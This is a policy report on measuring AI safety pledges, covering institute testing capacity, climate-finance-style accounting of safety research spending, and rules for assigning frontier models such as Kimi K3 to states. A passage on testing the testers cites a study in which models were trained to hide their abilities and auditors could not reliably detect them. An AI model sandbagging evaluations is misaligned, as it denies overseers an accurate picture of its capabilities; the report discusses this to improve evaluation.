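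Members created the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and, after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to a new focus on long-term priorities and announces the UK as coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. It also describes the network's work better, since members mostly study how to test models and do not jointly decide which are safe.

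Members divide this work loosely. Singapore and the UK each led parts of the joint tests, and the American centre hosted the San Diego talks on automated evaluation. NIST (2026) said that the preliminary consensus reached there reflected many of the centre's own efforts, and that the centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference.

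No member has publicly taken responsibility for testing for a particular danger on behalf of the others. If the UK always tested for cyberattacks and Japan for biological weapons, for example, each could develop deeper expertise than if it tried to cover everything. But a government may be reluctant to give up its own testing for a danger it considers a matter of national security, or to share the results.

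The membership may grow, as the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, backed the creation of a Dutch institute in September 2026, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). Opening it would raise the number of institutes by one, but its contribution to the world's capacity would depend on whether it could do something the EU AI Office and neighbouring institutes could not, or share work they were too busy to finish.

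### How other fields assess regulators

Governments can invite foreign regulators to examine their nuclear regulator through the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service. The government first assesses itself against the agency's safety standards. A team of senior regulators from other countries then spends about two weeks interviewing staff and watching inspections. The team makes recommendations, and a later team checks whether the government has followed them. The reviewers give no overall score, so nobody can rank countries by their results.

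Japan's experience shows the value and limits of this method. In 2007, reviewers found that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety, but asked it to clarify the roles of its two oversight bodies. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, a parliamentary commission concluded that the power industry had captured the regulators. The 2007 reviewers had examined the rules and procedures but had not revealed how weak the regulators were in practice. In 2016, another review team told Japan's new regulator to improve its inspections, and Japan changed the law the next year.

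The World Health Organization grades medicines regulators on functions such as approving drugs, inspecting factories and testing samples. It uses more than 250 indicators to assign a maturity level from 1 to 4, where 3 means a stable and well-functioning system. A regulator must meet the requirements for every function in the assessment, so excellent paperwork can't make up for a weak laboratory. In 2018 Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3. The grades give governments a clear target, but most of the world's regulators remain below level 3.

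Critics doubt that high grades always mean good performance. The WHO also organises voluntary Joint External Evaluations of how well countries can detect and respond to health emergencies. In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues found no correlation between countries' scores and how quickly they detected COVID-19 or how many people died of it. This was an imperfect test, since countries with better laboratories also counted more of their deaths. Still, a reviewer of AI institutes should expect the same problem, because an institute can have a plan, a budget and a trained team and yet perform badly when something new happens.

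### Testing the testers

Governments could instead measure what an institute does. One measure is the time it takes to evaluate a new model for a given danger, such as helping users carry out cyberattacks. This time should be counted from when the institute gets access, because an institute without legal powers can't control when a developer sends the model. Reviewers could record the wait for access separately, as a measure of how well the country's arrangements with developers work.

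Comparing institutes only by how quickly they test models would reward shallow tests, so the institutes would also need a shared exercise. Organisers could give each institute several models, some with a hidden dangerous skill, and ask which ones have it. Including harmless models matters because an institute could otherwise get full marks by calling every model dangerous.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK institute had one team train some models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably. If a well-funded institute can fail such an exercise, budget and staff are poor substitutes for it as a measure of capacity.

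The exercise would have to be fairly large, because an institute that guessed would have about a 5% chance of classifying at least 8 out of 10 models correctly. If twenty institutes guessed, one would probably do this well. Organisers would also need new models each time, or institutes would learn to recognise the old ones.

Chemical weapons inspectors already rely on a similar system. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends laboratories samples that may contain traces of relevant chemicals and gives them 15 days to report what they find. A laboratory qualifies to analyse real samples by doing well in several tests in a row, and it can later lose that qualification. Governments therefore know which foreign laboratories have recently shown that they can do the work, whatever their budgets.

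An AI safety pledge could take this form: "Our institute will test any frontier model for cyberattack skills within 20 working days of getting access, using the agreed computing budget, and will pass the shared exercise every year." Reviewers could compare two such pledges by their deadlines, provided both institutes passed the same exercise.

Governments could add up part of their testing capacity. A team that takes 20 working days to test a model for one danger can test about 12 models a year. If developers released 24 frontier models a year, two such teams could test them all for that danger, as long as they divided the models between them and the releases didn't all come at once. Governments would then know whether they had enough testers, but not whether the tests were good enough to keep people safe.

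## Research spending and the lesson of climate finance

A government could avoid the problems of counting tests and ranking institutes by pledging money for AI safety research. Any state can pay for research, even one with no AI developers, and pounds convert easily into dollars. Governments have made a joint pledge in dollars to support climate action in poorer countries, but two careful estimates of what they delivered in 2024 differ by about $100 billion.

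Developed countries committed at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, and later extended the goal to 2025. The OECD has tracked their progress since 2015 at the request of donor countries. Its total for 2024 was $136.7 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). For the same year, Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a methodology note for the charity Oxfam, estimate the real effort at $32.7–44.7 billion. They accept that the official figures follow the counting method that developed countries agreed on, but they object to that method.

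### What counts towards $100 billion

The Center for Global Development's *Baselines and Ambition* points out that the climate finance goal had no agreed baseline and that governments never settled what climate finance is or how to measure it.

Loans cause the largest disagreement, because governments and development banks lend much of the money instead of giving it away. The OECD counts a loan at face value, meaning the full amount lent. Oxfam counts only the part that the lender gives up by offering easier terms than the market would. Analysts call this part the grant element when they express it as a share of the loan:

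grant element = 1 − (present value of expected repayments ÷ face value)

The present value is what future repayments are worth today. It depends on a discount rate. A higher rate makes distant repayments worth less, so the loan looks more generous.

The next problem is whether to count private money. Governments promised to "mobilise" funds, so the OECD includes private investment that public money helped to attract, such as a bank loan made because of a public guarantee. This came to $30.5 billion in 2024, a third more than in 2023, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Oxfam excludes all of it because private investment is not assistance from one country to another. The OECD's rules prevent double counting by dividing the credit when several public bodies support one project, but it is harder to establish that the investor would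 not have invested anyway.

Many projects are only partly about climate. Aid agencies give each project a label called a Rio marker, which is 2 if climate is a principal goal, 1 if it is a significant but secondary goal, and 0 if it is neither. Many governments then convert the marker into the percentage of the project's money that they count as climate finance. For a project marked 1, some count 30% and others count 100%.

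Governments also said the money would be new and additional, but never agreed on what it should be additional to. The Center for Global Development's *How Much Climate ODA Is New and Additional?* compares two baselines. Aid of the kinds that could pay for climate work rose from $103 billion in 2009 to $143 billion in 2021, so up to $40 billion a year could be additional to the 2009 level. As a share of donors' national income, it stayed at about 0.25%, so on that baseline none of it was additional. Devex's *Is climate finance diverting from development assistance?* reports that researchers at the same centre found that more than half of the countries obliged to provide climate finance had adopted a definition that counts all of it as new and additional.

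Finally, a government may commit money that it never pays out. If it signs a $100 million agreement in 2024, pays $20 million a year and cancels after two years, it leaves $60 million unpaid. Development Initiatives wants governments to agree on a stricter definition of a commitment and to track spending against each one.

### One loan, two methods

Suppose a government lends $100 million for a coastal road with flood defences. The borrower pays 2% interest a year and repays the whole sum after 15 years. The government marks climate as a secondary goal and counts half of the loan as climate finance.

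Oxfam bases its discount rate on what the lender pays to borrow, plus a margin for the risk that the loan goes unpaid. If these are 3% and 2%, the rate is 5%. The interest payments are then worth $20.8 million today and the final repayment $48.1 million, for a total of $68.9 million, so the grant element is about 31%.

| Step | Official count | Oxfam, low estimate | Oxfam, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
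| Face value | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Share counted as climate | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Grant element | Not used | 31% | 31% |
| Amount counted | $50m | $9.3m | $15.6m |

If the loan paid for a project entirely about climate, the government could report $100 million, while Oxfam would count $26–31 million. Any private money the loan attracted would raise only the official total.

The grant element of a loan also varies by lender. For 2024, Kowalzig and colleagues estimate an average of 24% for Germany's concessional loans (those on easier terms than the market's) and 42% for Japan's. Their estimate for the World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, is −4.6%, so the bank could expect a small profit after allowing for borrowing costs and the risk of default. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024*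 attributes 71.3% of the bank's finance to developed countries, so a $100 million climate loan from it would add about $71 million to the official total.

### Where the $100 billion difference comes from

The same choices, applied to all the money reported for 2024, produce the two totals. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Source of the money | OECD | Oxfam | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
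| Governments directly | 43.9 | 18.9–28.0 | 15.9–25.0 |
| Development banks | 50.5 | 9.9–11.3 | 39.2–40.6 |
| Climate funds and similar bodies | 7.2 | 4.0–5.4 | 1.8–3.2 |
| Export credits | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Private investors | 30.6 | 0 | 30.6 |
| Total | 136.7 | 32.7–44.7 | 92.0–104.0 |

Development banks account for about $40 billion of the difference. Oxfam accepts the banks' own figures for how much of each project is about climate, so nearly all of that $40 billion comes from how Oxfam values loans and investments. Leaving out private money and export credits accounts for another $35 billion. The remaining $18–28 billion comes from both the treatment of loans and judgements about which projects are really about climate.

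The choice of discount rate matters much less. Kowalzig and colleagues repeated the calculation with the OECD's standard method for grant equivalents, which uses higher rates, and got $36.6–49.3 billion. Both totals include money that would have gone to poorer countries anyway, so a strict test of additionality would reduce them.

Each estimate is reasonable for a different purpose. A ministry planning a wind farm needs to know how much it can borrow, which is the face value. Taxpayers and other donors who want to know what a government gave up need the grant equivalent. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* objects that the OECD's figures reflect the donors' view and that export credits mainly benefit companies in rich countries. Both are fair criticisms of the official total as a measure of generosity. But Oxfam's method is harsh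 in places, since it counts guarantees and share purchases as zero even though a public body can lose money on them.

Oxfam's figures are also a poor basis for ranking donors. For many projects, its high estimate uses the government's own climate percentage when that is lower than Oxfam's, so a government that counts cautiously gets a lower score than one that counts generously. Kowalzig and colleagues say they did not design the method to compare countries.

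### The $300 billion goal

In November 2024, governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead", according to UNFCCC's *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024). They also called on all actors to enable at least $1.3 trillion a year from public and private sources. Pettinotti, Tan and Watson stress in *The New Collective Quantified Goal decision* (2025) that the $1.3 trillion figure is a call and not a commitment.

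The new goal is three times the old one in dollar terms, but governments also changed what counts towards it. The OECD counted only the share of development banks' climate finance that it attributed to developed countries. Governments now intend to count all of it, plus the private money it mobilises. In 2024, the share attributed to developing countries was $20.8 billion of bank finance and $6.6 billion of private money. Including it would have raised that year's total from $136.7 billion to about $164 billion with no extra spending. Inflation also reduces the real increase. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what $207 billion bought in 2020.

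Governments also improved the review process. A UNFCCC committee will report on progress every two years from 2028, and governments will review the decision in 2030. But they left most of the accounting dispute unresolved. Pettinotti and colleagues note that the decision does not require reporting in grant equivalents, fix the share of loans or make clear which private money counts towards which figure. Developing countries may contribute voluntarily, but it is unclear whether these contributions count towards the $300 billion. Climate Funds Update (2026) adds that it is also unclear whether money for loss and damage, meaning past and future harm from climate change, counts.

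Governments had another chance to clarify the rules at COP 31 in Antalya in November 2026. They adopted a decision on a climate finance work programme but failed to agree on the conference's main political text, according to a report for a campaigning network, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

Reviewers can at least compare the climate finance goal with an estimate of need. The costed needs in developing countries' own climate plans come to $455–584 billion a year up to 2030, so even $300 billion of grants would fall short. Nobody has made a comparable list of the AI safety research the world needs and what it would cost.

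### Public money for AI safety research

There seems to be no official total for public spending on AI safety research, for any large country or for the world. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted papers instead and estimated that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. A reviewer cannot convert that share into spending, because one paper may need only a laptop and another a supercomputer.

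The UK's Alignment Project, led by the AI Security Institute, is among the better documented public programmes. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported its initial budget of £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

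| Programme | Amount | Period | What the amount includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Alignment Project | Over £27m | First round, 2025–26 | Money from governments, companies and charities |
| UK: Safeguarded AI, run by the research agency ARIA | £59m | Several years from 2024 | Public money for mathematical safety guarantees |
| UK: Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £8.5m | From 2024 | Public money for research on AI's effects across society |
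| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | Running costs as well as research |
| EU: ELSA, a network on secure and safe AI | About €7.5m | Three years from 2022 | Research, and coordination between laboratories |
| US: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9m | Awards made in 2023 | Public and charitable money |
| US: Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society | $20m | Five years from 2023 | Research on trust, fairness and public participation |

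The table is incomplete, and adding up its rows would give a misleading total. The amounts cover different periods, and Canada's includes office costs. ARIA and Canada's institute also support the Alignment Project, so the total might count some money twice. The last row would count under a broad definition of AI safety but perhaps not under one limited to catastrophic risks. The table also cannot include promises without an amount, such as the call for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

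### The same disputes in AI safety

The Alignment Project already raises the question of how to count mobilised money. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the project's £27 million fund, about a fifth, and other companies and charities also contributed. The UK could describe its contribution as its own payment, all the public money or the whole fund. If the UK and its partner governments, Canada and Australia, each reported the whole fund, reviewers would count £81 million. The OECD's method for climate finance would prevent this by crediting each government with only its attributed share.

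Computing credits raise a problem similar to that of loans, because their stated value may differ greatly from what the giver gives up. At its launch, the Alignment Project offered researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. The British biosecurity laboratory announced in October 2026 will get £100 million in cash and up to £200 million in model credits. If the credits cost the companies a hypothetical 30% of list price, the full package would be worth £300 million at list prices but £160 million at cost. The laboratory might value the credits at a third figure, the amount it would have paid for them with its own money. Any credits it would not have bought at list price are worth less than that price to it.

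The project also offers venture capital for companies that sell alignment products. Investors hope to get this money back with a profit, so a method like Oxfam's would count none of it.

Research funding commitments can also fall through. In February 2026, the UK government said a second round of grants would open that summer. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, now states that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. A reviewer who had recorded the second round as spending would have to remove it.

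The most difficult question is what counts as safety research, because the same work can also improve a commercial product. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and they may discover how to detect deception or how to make the model faster. Robustness research makes models harder to trick and more reliable as products. Evaluations find dangerous skills, but a developer can use the same results to decide what to improve. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it then helped to turn language models into commercially successful chatbots.

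Statistics can help a little with this problem. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities and found that many of these scores rose as the models became more capable. Research that raises only such a score may not deserve to count as safety research. This test would be unfair to some projects, though, because a method can make models both safer and more useful. It can also be applied only after the research is finished, when the government has already reported the spending.

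National budgets also include items that may or may not count as AI safety. The British package includes £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). These would help against an attack planned with AI, but also against a natural epidemic. HM Treasury lists £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs, which some people would call AI safety and others labour economics.

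Such loose boundaries make relabelling easy. A government could reclassify an existing £20 million project on reliable aircraft software as AI safety research and report £20 million of growth. A fixed baseline would reveal this only if the government had to revise its past figures under the new definition. A project counted in 2027 would then also count in 2026, and the reported growth would disappear.

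### Research statistics and aid markers

The OECD's *Frascati Manual* already gives statisticians rules for deciding what counts as research. The activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome and systematic, and other people must be able to reproduce or use the results. Inventing a way to detect models that hide their abilities would qualify. Running the same test on a tenth model would be routine work, which an institute would report separately.

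The manual also recommends asking the organisations that do the research what they spent on it. This would solve two of the climate finance problems. A laboratory in Toronto would report a British grant once, however many governments had contributed to the fund, and would report only the money it had spent. But following the manual would not show whether the research was about safety, because its main categories for government budgets are broad purposes such as health, energy and defence.

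Policy markers could fill that gap. A grant would get a 2 if safety was the reason for funding it, a 1 if safety was a secondary goal, and a 0 otherwise. Agencies decide whether climate is a project's principal goal partly by asking if they would have funded the project without that goal. The same question suits research with two uses. A study of deception in language models would probably get a 2, while a project to make delivery robots more reliable would get a 1 at most.

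Suppose a state spends £100 million on AI research: £10 million on projects marked 2, £60 million on projects marked 1 and the rest on projects marked 0. If it counts the secondary projects (those marked 1) in full, it can report £70 million of safety research. If it counts only 30% of their spending, it can report £28 million. Governments could avoid this dispute by publishing the £10 million and the £60 million separately and never converting the markers into percentages. Reviewers could then compare states on each figure.

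The markers would still depend on officials who want their government to look generous. Kowalzig and colleagues cite several studies that found donors too quick to label projects as climate work. Governments could ask researchers from other countries to mark a random sample of grants without seeing the official labels. If officials had marked 40 grants in the sample as a 2 and the outside researchers had marked only 20 that way, reviewers would know to distrust the headline figure. This check would take little work because most grants have a public summary, but it would have to exclude classified research.

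### Whether to pledge money anyway

A spending pledge would suit the many countries that have no frontier developers. A testing law would change little there, but their universities might still make a useful discovery. A discovery in one laboratory can benefit every country, so extra money anywhere can help, provided the researchers are competent and do not all pursue the same idea.

In 2015, 20 countries launched Mission Innovation, in which each promised to seek to double its public spending on clean energy research within five years. Each government chose its own baseline and its own list of clean technologies, so the national figures were hard to compare. But the countries also had a rough joint target of raising spending from about $15 billion a year to $30 billion, so outsiders could see that spending rose by several billion dollars a year but did not double. None of the joint AI safety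 declarations since 2023 has a target that would allow such a check.

Checking whether a funding pledge was met can take a long time. The OECD plans to publish its final report on the $100 billion goal in 2027, two years after the goal expired. On the same timetable, a government would not have to account for the AI safety money it pledged until several generations of models later. But grants are easier to track than international loans, and a ministry could publish its payments every quarter.

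Money is also a poor measure of results. A government that pays twice the usual salary for the same researcher appears to contribute twice as much, while a country with low wages appears to contribute less for equal work. If several governments raise their budgets at once, they may compete for the same few specialists and drive up pay without getting much more research. A pledge measured in working time would avoid some of these problems, but it would leave out computing power, one of the largest costs of studying frontier models.

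A reviewer would also have no way to know how much spending is enough. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed in *Science* that technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. A share is easy to compare between large and small states, but this one is a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of the spending needed to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. A government could also reach a third by cutting its other AI research, without spending any more on safety.

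These weaknesses are tolerable if the pledge is precise and nobody mistakes it for a measure of safety. For example, a government might promise to pay out £50 million of its own cash over three years to projects whose principal goal is safety, in addition to what it spent in 2026 under the same definition. It would list computing credits and company donations separately and publish every grant.

Governments that care more about results could offer prizes, such as one for a method that reliably detects when models are hiding their abilities. Because they would pay nothing until somebody succeeded, an unclaimed £50 million prize would not count towards a spending pledge, even though £50 million of failed research would count in full.

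## Which state a frontier model counts towards

A government that pledges to test frontier models or cap their training compute has to say which models are its own, a question that doesn't arise when it pledges its own money. The chips a model uses, the company that develops it and its customers can all be in different states, so two governments with identical pledges might both claim the same model, or each might leave it to the other.

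### The Kimi models

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and there are conflicting accounts of where it trained the model. The Next Web reported that Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, claimed that it had also used newer Nvidia chips in Thailand (Tom's Hardware, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract for 32 servers with banned chips, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

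Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so other companies can build on them. The American company Cursor used an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, as the base for its coding model Composer 2. Cursor accessed it through Fireworks AI's platform, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Cursor's estimate that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base.

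A pledge could cover models by territory (where the computing happens), by nationality (where the company is based or controlled) or by market (where someone offers the model).

| Rule | Kimi K3 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | China, Thailand or both | Wherever Moonshot trained the base and Cursor trained the rest |
| Nationality | China | United States |
| Market | Every state where someone offers it | Every state where Cursor offers it |

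### Territory

A territorial rule is the natural one for a cap on compute because it gives responsibility to the state whose officials can enter the data centre, read its power meter and question its staff. One half of a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is territorial. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any user in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

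The rule's weakness is that developers can rent computing almost anywhere. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("Risks are rising for Chinese companies that use South-East Asian computing") describes a common compromise in which Chinese companies train models abroad and run them at home. In August 2026 this was mostly legal, because US export law controlled shipments of chips but had few rules on renting them. In November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for chips at small European cloud companies (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

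A developer could also divide one training run among several states. If Alibaba's 20,000 chips were H200s, as The Next Web's sources say, 60 days of training at 40% of their peak speed would come to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that were split evenly among data centres in five states, each would host 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each state set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for computing on its territory, no state's pledge would cover the model.

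Hosting chips also gives a state less control than it may seem to. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that real autonomy depends on who owns and supplies the machines as well as on where they stand. Thai inspectors could confirm that a data centre was busy, but they might learn little about a model that a Beijing company was training there over the internet.

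### Nationality

The other half of the November rule depends on where the customer is headquartered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places count too. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already applied this test to companies that bought chips, as its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. The new rule extends it to companies that rent them.

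The rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance. Each chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the total is the sum over all the chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Officials add together data centres that work as a unit, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a run between them.

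The rule affected at least one company. Within days, Moonshot dropped its plan to use a data centre in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

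Although this is an export control, a government could use the same test in a safety pledge to define which developers it will supervise. A nationality rule suits duties that begin before release, because the home state usually has authority over a company's managers and records while a model is still secret. But the rule would miss foreign models that people in the country use. An American pledge limited to American companies, for example, would exclude Kimi K3, although anyone in the United States can download it.

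Companies can also have more than one nationality. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent. Both countries would count its models if Britain went by headquarters and the United States by ultimate parent, and neither would if they swapped rules. A developer could also move its headquarters, as Manus, a maker of AI agents, did in 2025 when it left China for Singapore. But moving a company is slower and more conspicuous than renting a different data centre, so a rule based on nationality is probably harder to evade than one based on data centre location.

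### Market

The EU's AI Act applies to developers who place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and wherever they trained it. China's rules for generative AI likewise apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A market rule lets a state with no frontier developers protect its users, and the threat of losing customers gives foreign companies a reason to comply.

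It applies to a model late, though, and may never apply to one that stays inside the company. A developer can also withhold a product from a market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Withholding works less well for open-weight models, since someone else can bring them into the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company becomes responsible for the model.

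Composer 2 shows how responsibility can pass to a company that modifies a model. If a quarter of the compute came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had. The EU treats the modifier as a provider at one-third of the original model's compute, so Cursor would be far above the threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the quarter as a share of pretraining only, which would put Cursor even further above it. So if Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, the EU can hold Cursor responsible for its changes without dealing with Moonshot.

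### How the totals change

Most published statistics already use one of these rules, often with little discussion. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) also assigns each model to the location of the main organisation behind it.

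Computing power is usually counted by territory. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart that cites Epoch AI, gives the United States about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute, China 15% and the EU less than 5%. The United States therefore leads China by five to one in compute but by less than two to one in models. Part of this difference must come from comparing machines with models, so the choice of rule cannot explain all of it.

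MUFG writes that the United States "controls" its share, but the figures seem to come from data on where clusters are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because many customers connect remotely. Epoch AI estimates that its cluster data covered only 10–20% of global capacity in March 2025, and it has since retired the dataset.

Singapore is a cleaner example, because only the rule for assigning sales to a state changes. Caijing reports that customers billed there provide about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but that more than 99% of the equipment billed to Singapore goes elsewhere. Singapore is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips when sales are counted by billing address, but the same sales give it a share of less than 0.25% when they are counted by the equipment's location.

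The EU would gain most from a market rule. In May 2026, Epoch AI listed about 18 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If their developers offered all of them in the EU, a market rule would let the EU include them all in a testing pledge, while a nationality rule would let it include very few.

### Territory and consumption in climate accounts

Climate negotiators faced a similar choice and settled on territory. Each government reports the emissions released within its borders, and its NDC usually refers to that total. A consumption-based account instead assigns the emissions from making goods to the country that uses them. In 2021 British territorial emissions were roughly 425 million tonnes of CO2e, while British consumption caused roughly 700 million, because Britain imports so much. For China, a large exporter, the consumption figure is lower than the territorial one.

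Either method can give a correct world total if every country uses it, but mixing them can leave emissions out or count them twice. Suppose a Chinese factory emits a tonne making a washing machine for a British home. If China reported by consumption and Britain by territory, neither country would count the tonne, and if they swapped methods, both would count it.

AI pledges would have the same problem if countries used different rules for which models count. If China covered only models trained on its soil, and Thailand covered only models by Thai companies, neither pledge would cover a model that the Chinese company Moonshot trained in Thailand. If each country adopted the other's rule, both pledges would cover it. Even a single agreed rule can leave gaps. Under the climate rules, governments report emissions from international shipping and aviation fuel separately and leave them out of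 their national totals.

Governments that trade emissions cuts have a further problem, since the seller's inventory falls and the buyer also wants the credit. Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement they must make a corresponding adjustment:

emissions counted against the pledge = measured emissions + cuts sold − cuts bought

In the first such trade, Switzerland acquired 1,916 tonnes of emissions cuts from electric buses in Bangkok. Thailand has to add 1,916 tonnes to its emissions account, and Switzerland can subtract the same amount. Without this adjustment, both countries would have claimed the same cuts, for a total of 3,832 tonnes.

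### When two states test one model

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Both governments could report this as a test of a frontier model, although it is neither British nor American.

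An adjustment like the one in Article 6 would be easy to calculate. Suppose Britain reports 40 tests in a year and the United States 45, and that 15 of them were joint. The number of different tests is:

40 + 45 − 15 = 70

If each state takes half the credit for the joint tests, Britain has 32.5 and the United States 37.5, which again makes 70. Poleg's dashboard of training compute by country likewise divides a model's compute equally among the countries behind it. Equal shares are simple but unfair if one institute does most of the work.

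Published findings are a public good, so Britain knows just as much about Kimi K3 whether or not it gives the Americans half the credit. Governments would do better to keep two records. One would list each model once, with the dangers it has been tested for, to show what remains untested. The other would list the staff time and computing each state contributed, which governments can add up without counting anything twice.

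The list would need dates and versions. The institutes published their assessment a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 but four days before the planned release of its weights, so it might satisfy a pledge to test before releasing a model's weights, but not a pledge to test before any release. The assessment covered only cyberattacks and cannot replace tests of modified copies, which may have lost the original's safeguards.

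### Pledges by federations

Some of the most specific American duties on frontier developers are in the laws of California and New York. The federal government could describe those laws in a national pledge, much as a climate pledge can include the expected effects of state policies, but it could not promise they would last. State legislatures can repeal them, and the Supreme Court has held that the federal government cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. The federal government has more power to remove the duties than to guarantee them, since Congress can override state laws.

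The US federal government could make three kinds of promise. It could pledge federal action, such as testing by its own institute. It could report the state laws as they stood on a given date and name the developers they covered. The president could promise not to support overriding those laws, though that would not bind Congress. Reviewers should count each developer once, even if California and New York both regulate it.

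US states can also make their own pledges. After President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, a group of governors formed the US Climate Alliance and pledged to keep cutting emissions. Their states had no NDCs, but analysts could estimate how many tonnes of emissions their pledges would cut. California could make a similar pledge on AI, and it might cover more frontier models than most countries' pledges because so many frontier developers have their headquarters there.

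The EU divides the work more clearly. The Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Member states also remain responsible for national security. A pledge to evaluate frontier models under the Act would therefore have to come from the EU, but France or Germany could pledge to fund its own institute or to have its security agencies run tests.

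For their climate pledge, the EU and its members submit one joint NDC, and EU law then gives each member a target for sectors such as transport and buildings. By 2030 Germany must cut these emissions by 50% from 2005 levels, and Bulgaria by 10%. An AI pledge could likewise have one common part and a list of national contributions. A duty to test is harder to split into percentages, but members could divide the budget and the staff. Germany's payments into the EU budget would then count towards the EU's spending on its AI Office, and Germany would leave them out of its own total.

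### Whether overlap is harmless

If two regulators would both actually examine a model that their states claim, there is a good argument for letting states claim as many models as they like. One regulator may find what the other missed, and a developer that escapes one may still have to answer to the other. For a dangerous model, duplicating a test seems better than risking a gap.

Two regulators who share responsibility for a model may be less likely to test it than one with sole responsibility, if each expects the other to do it. Suppose a sole regulator would test the model properly 90% of the time, leaving it untested 10% of the time. If two regulators shared responsibility and each acted 60% of the time, they would leave it untested 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), assuming their decisions were independent. Each would have to act about 68% of the time to match the sole regulator.

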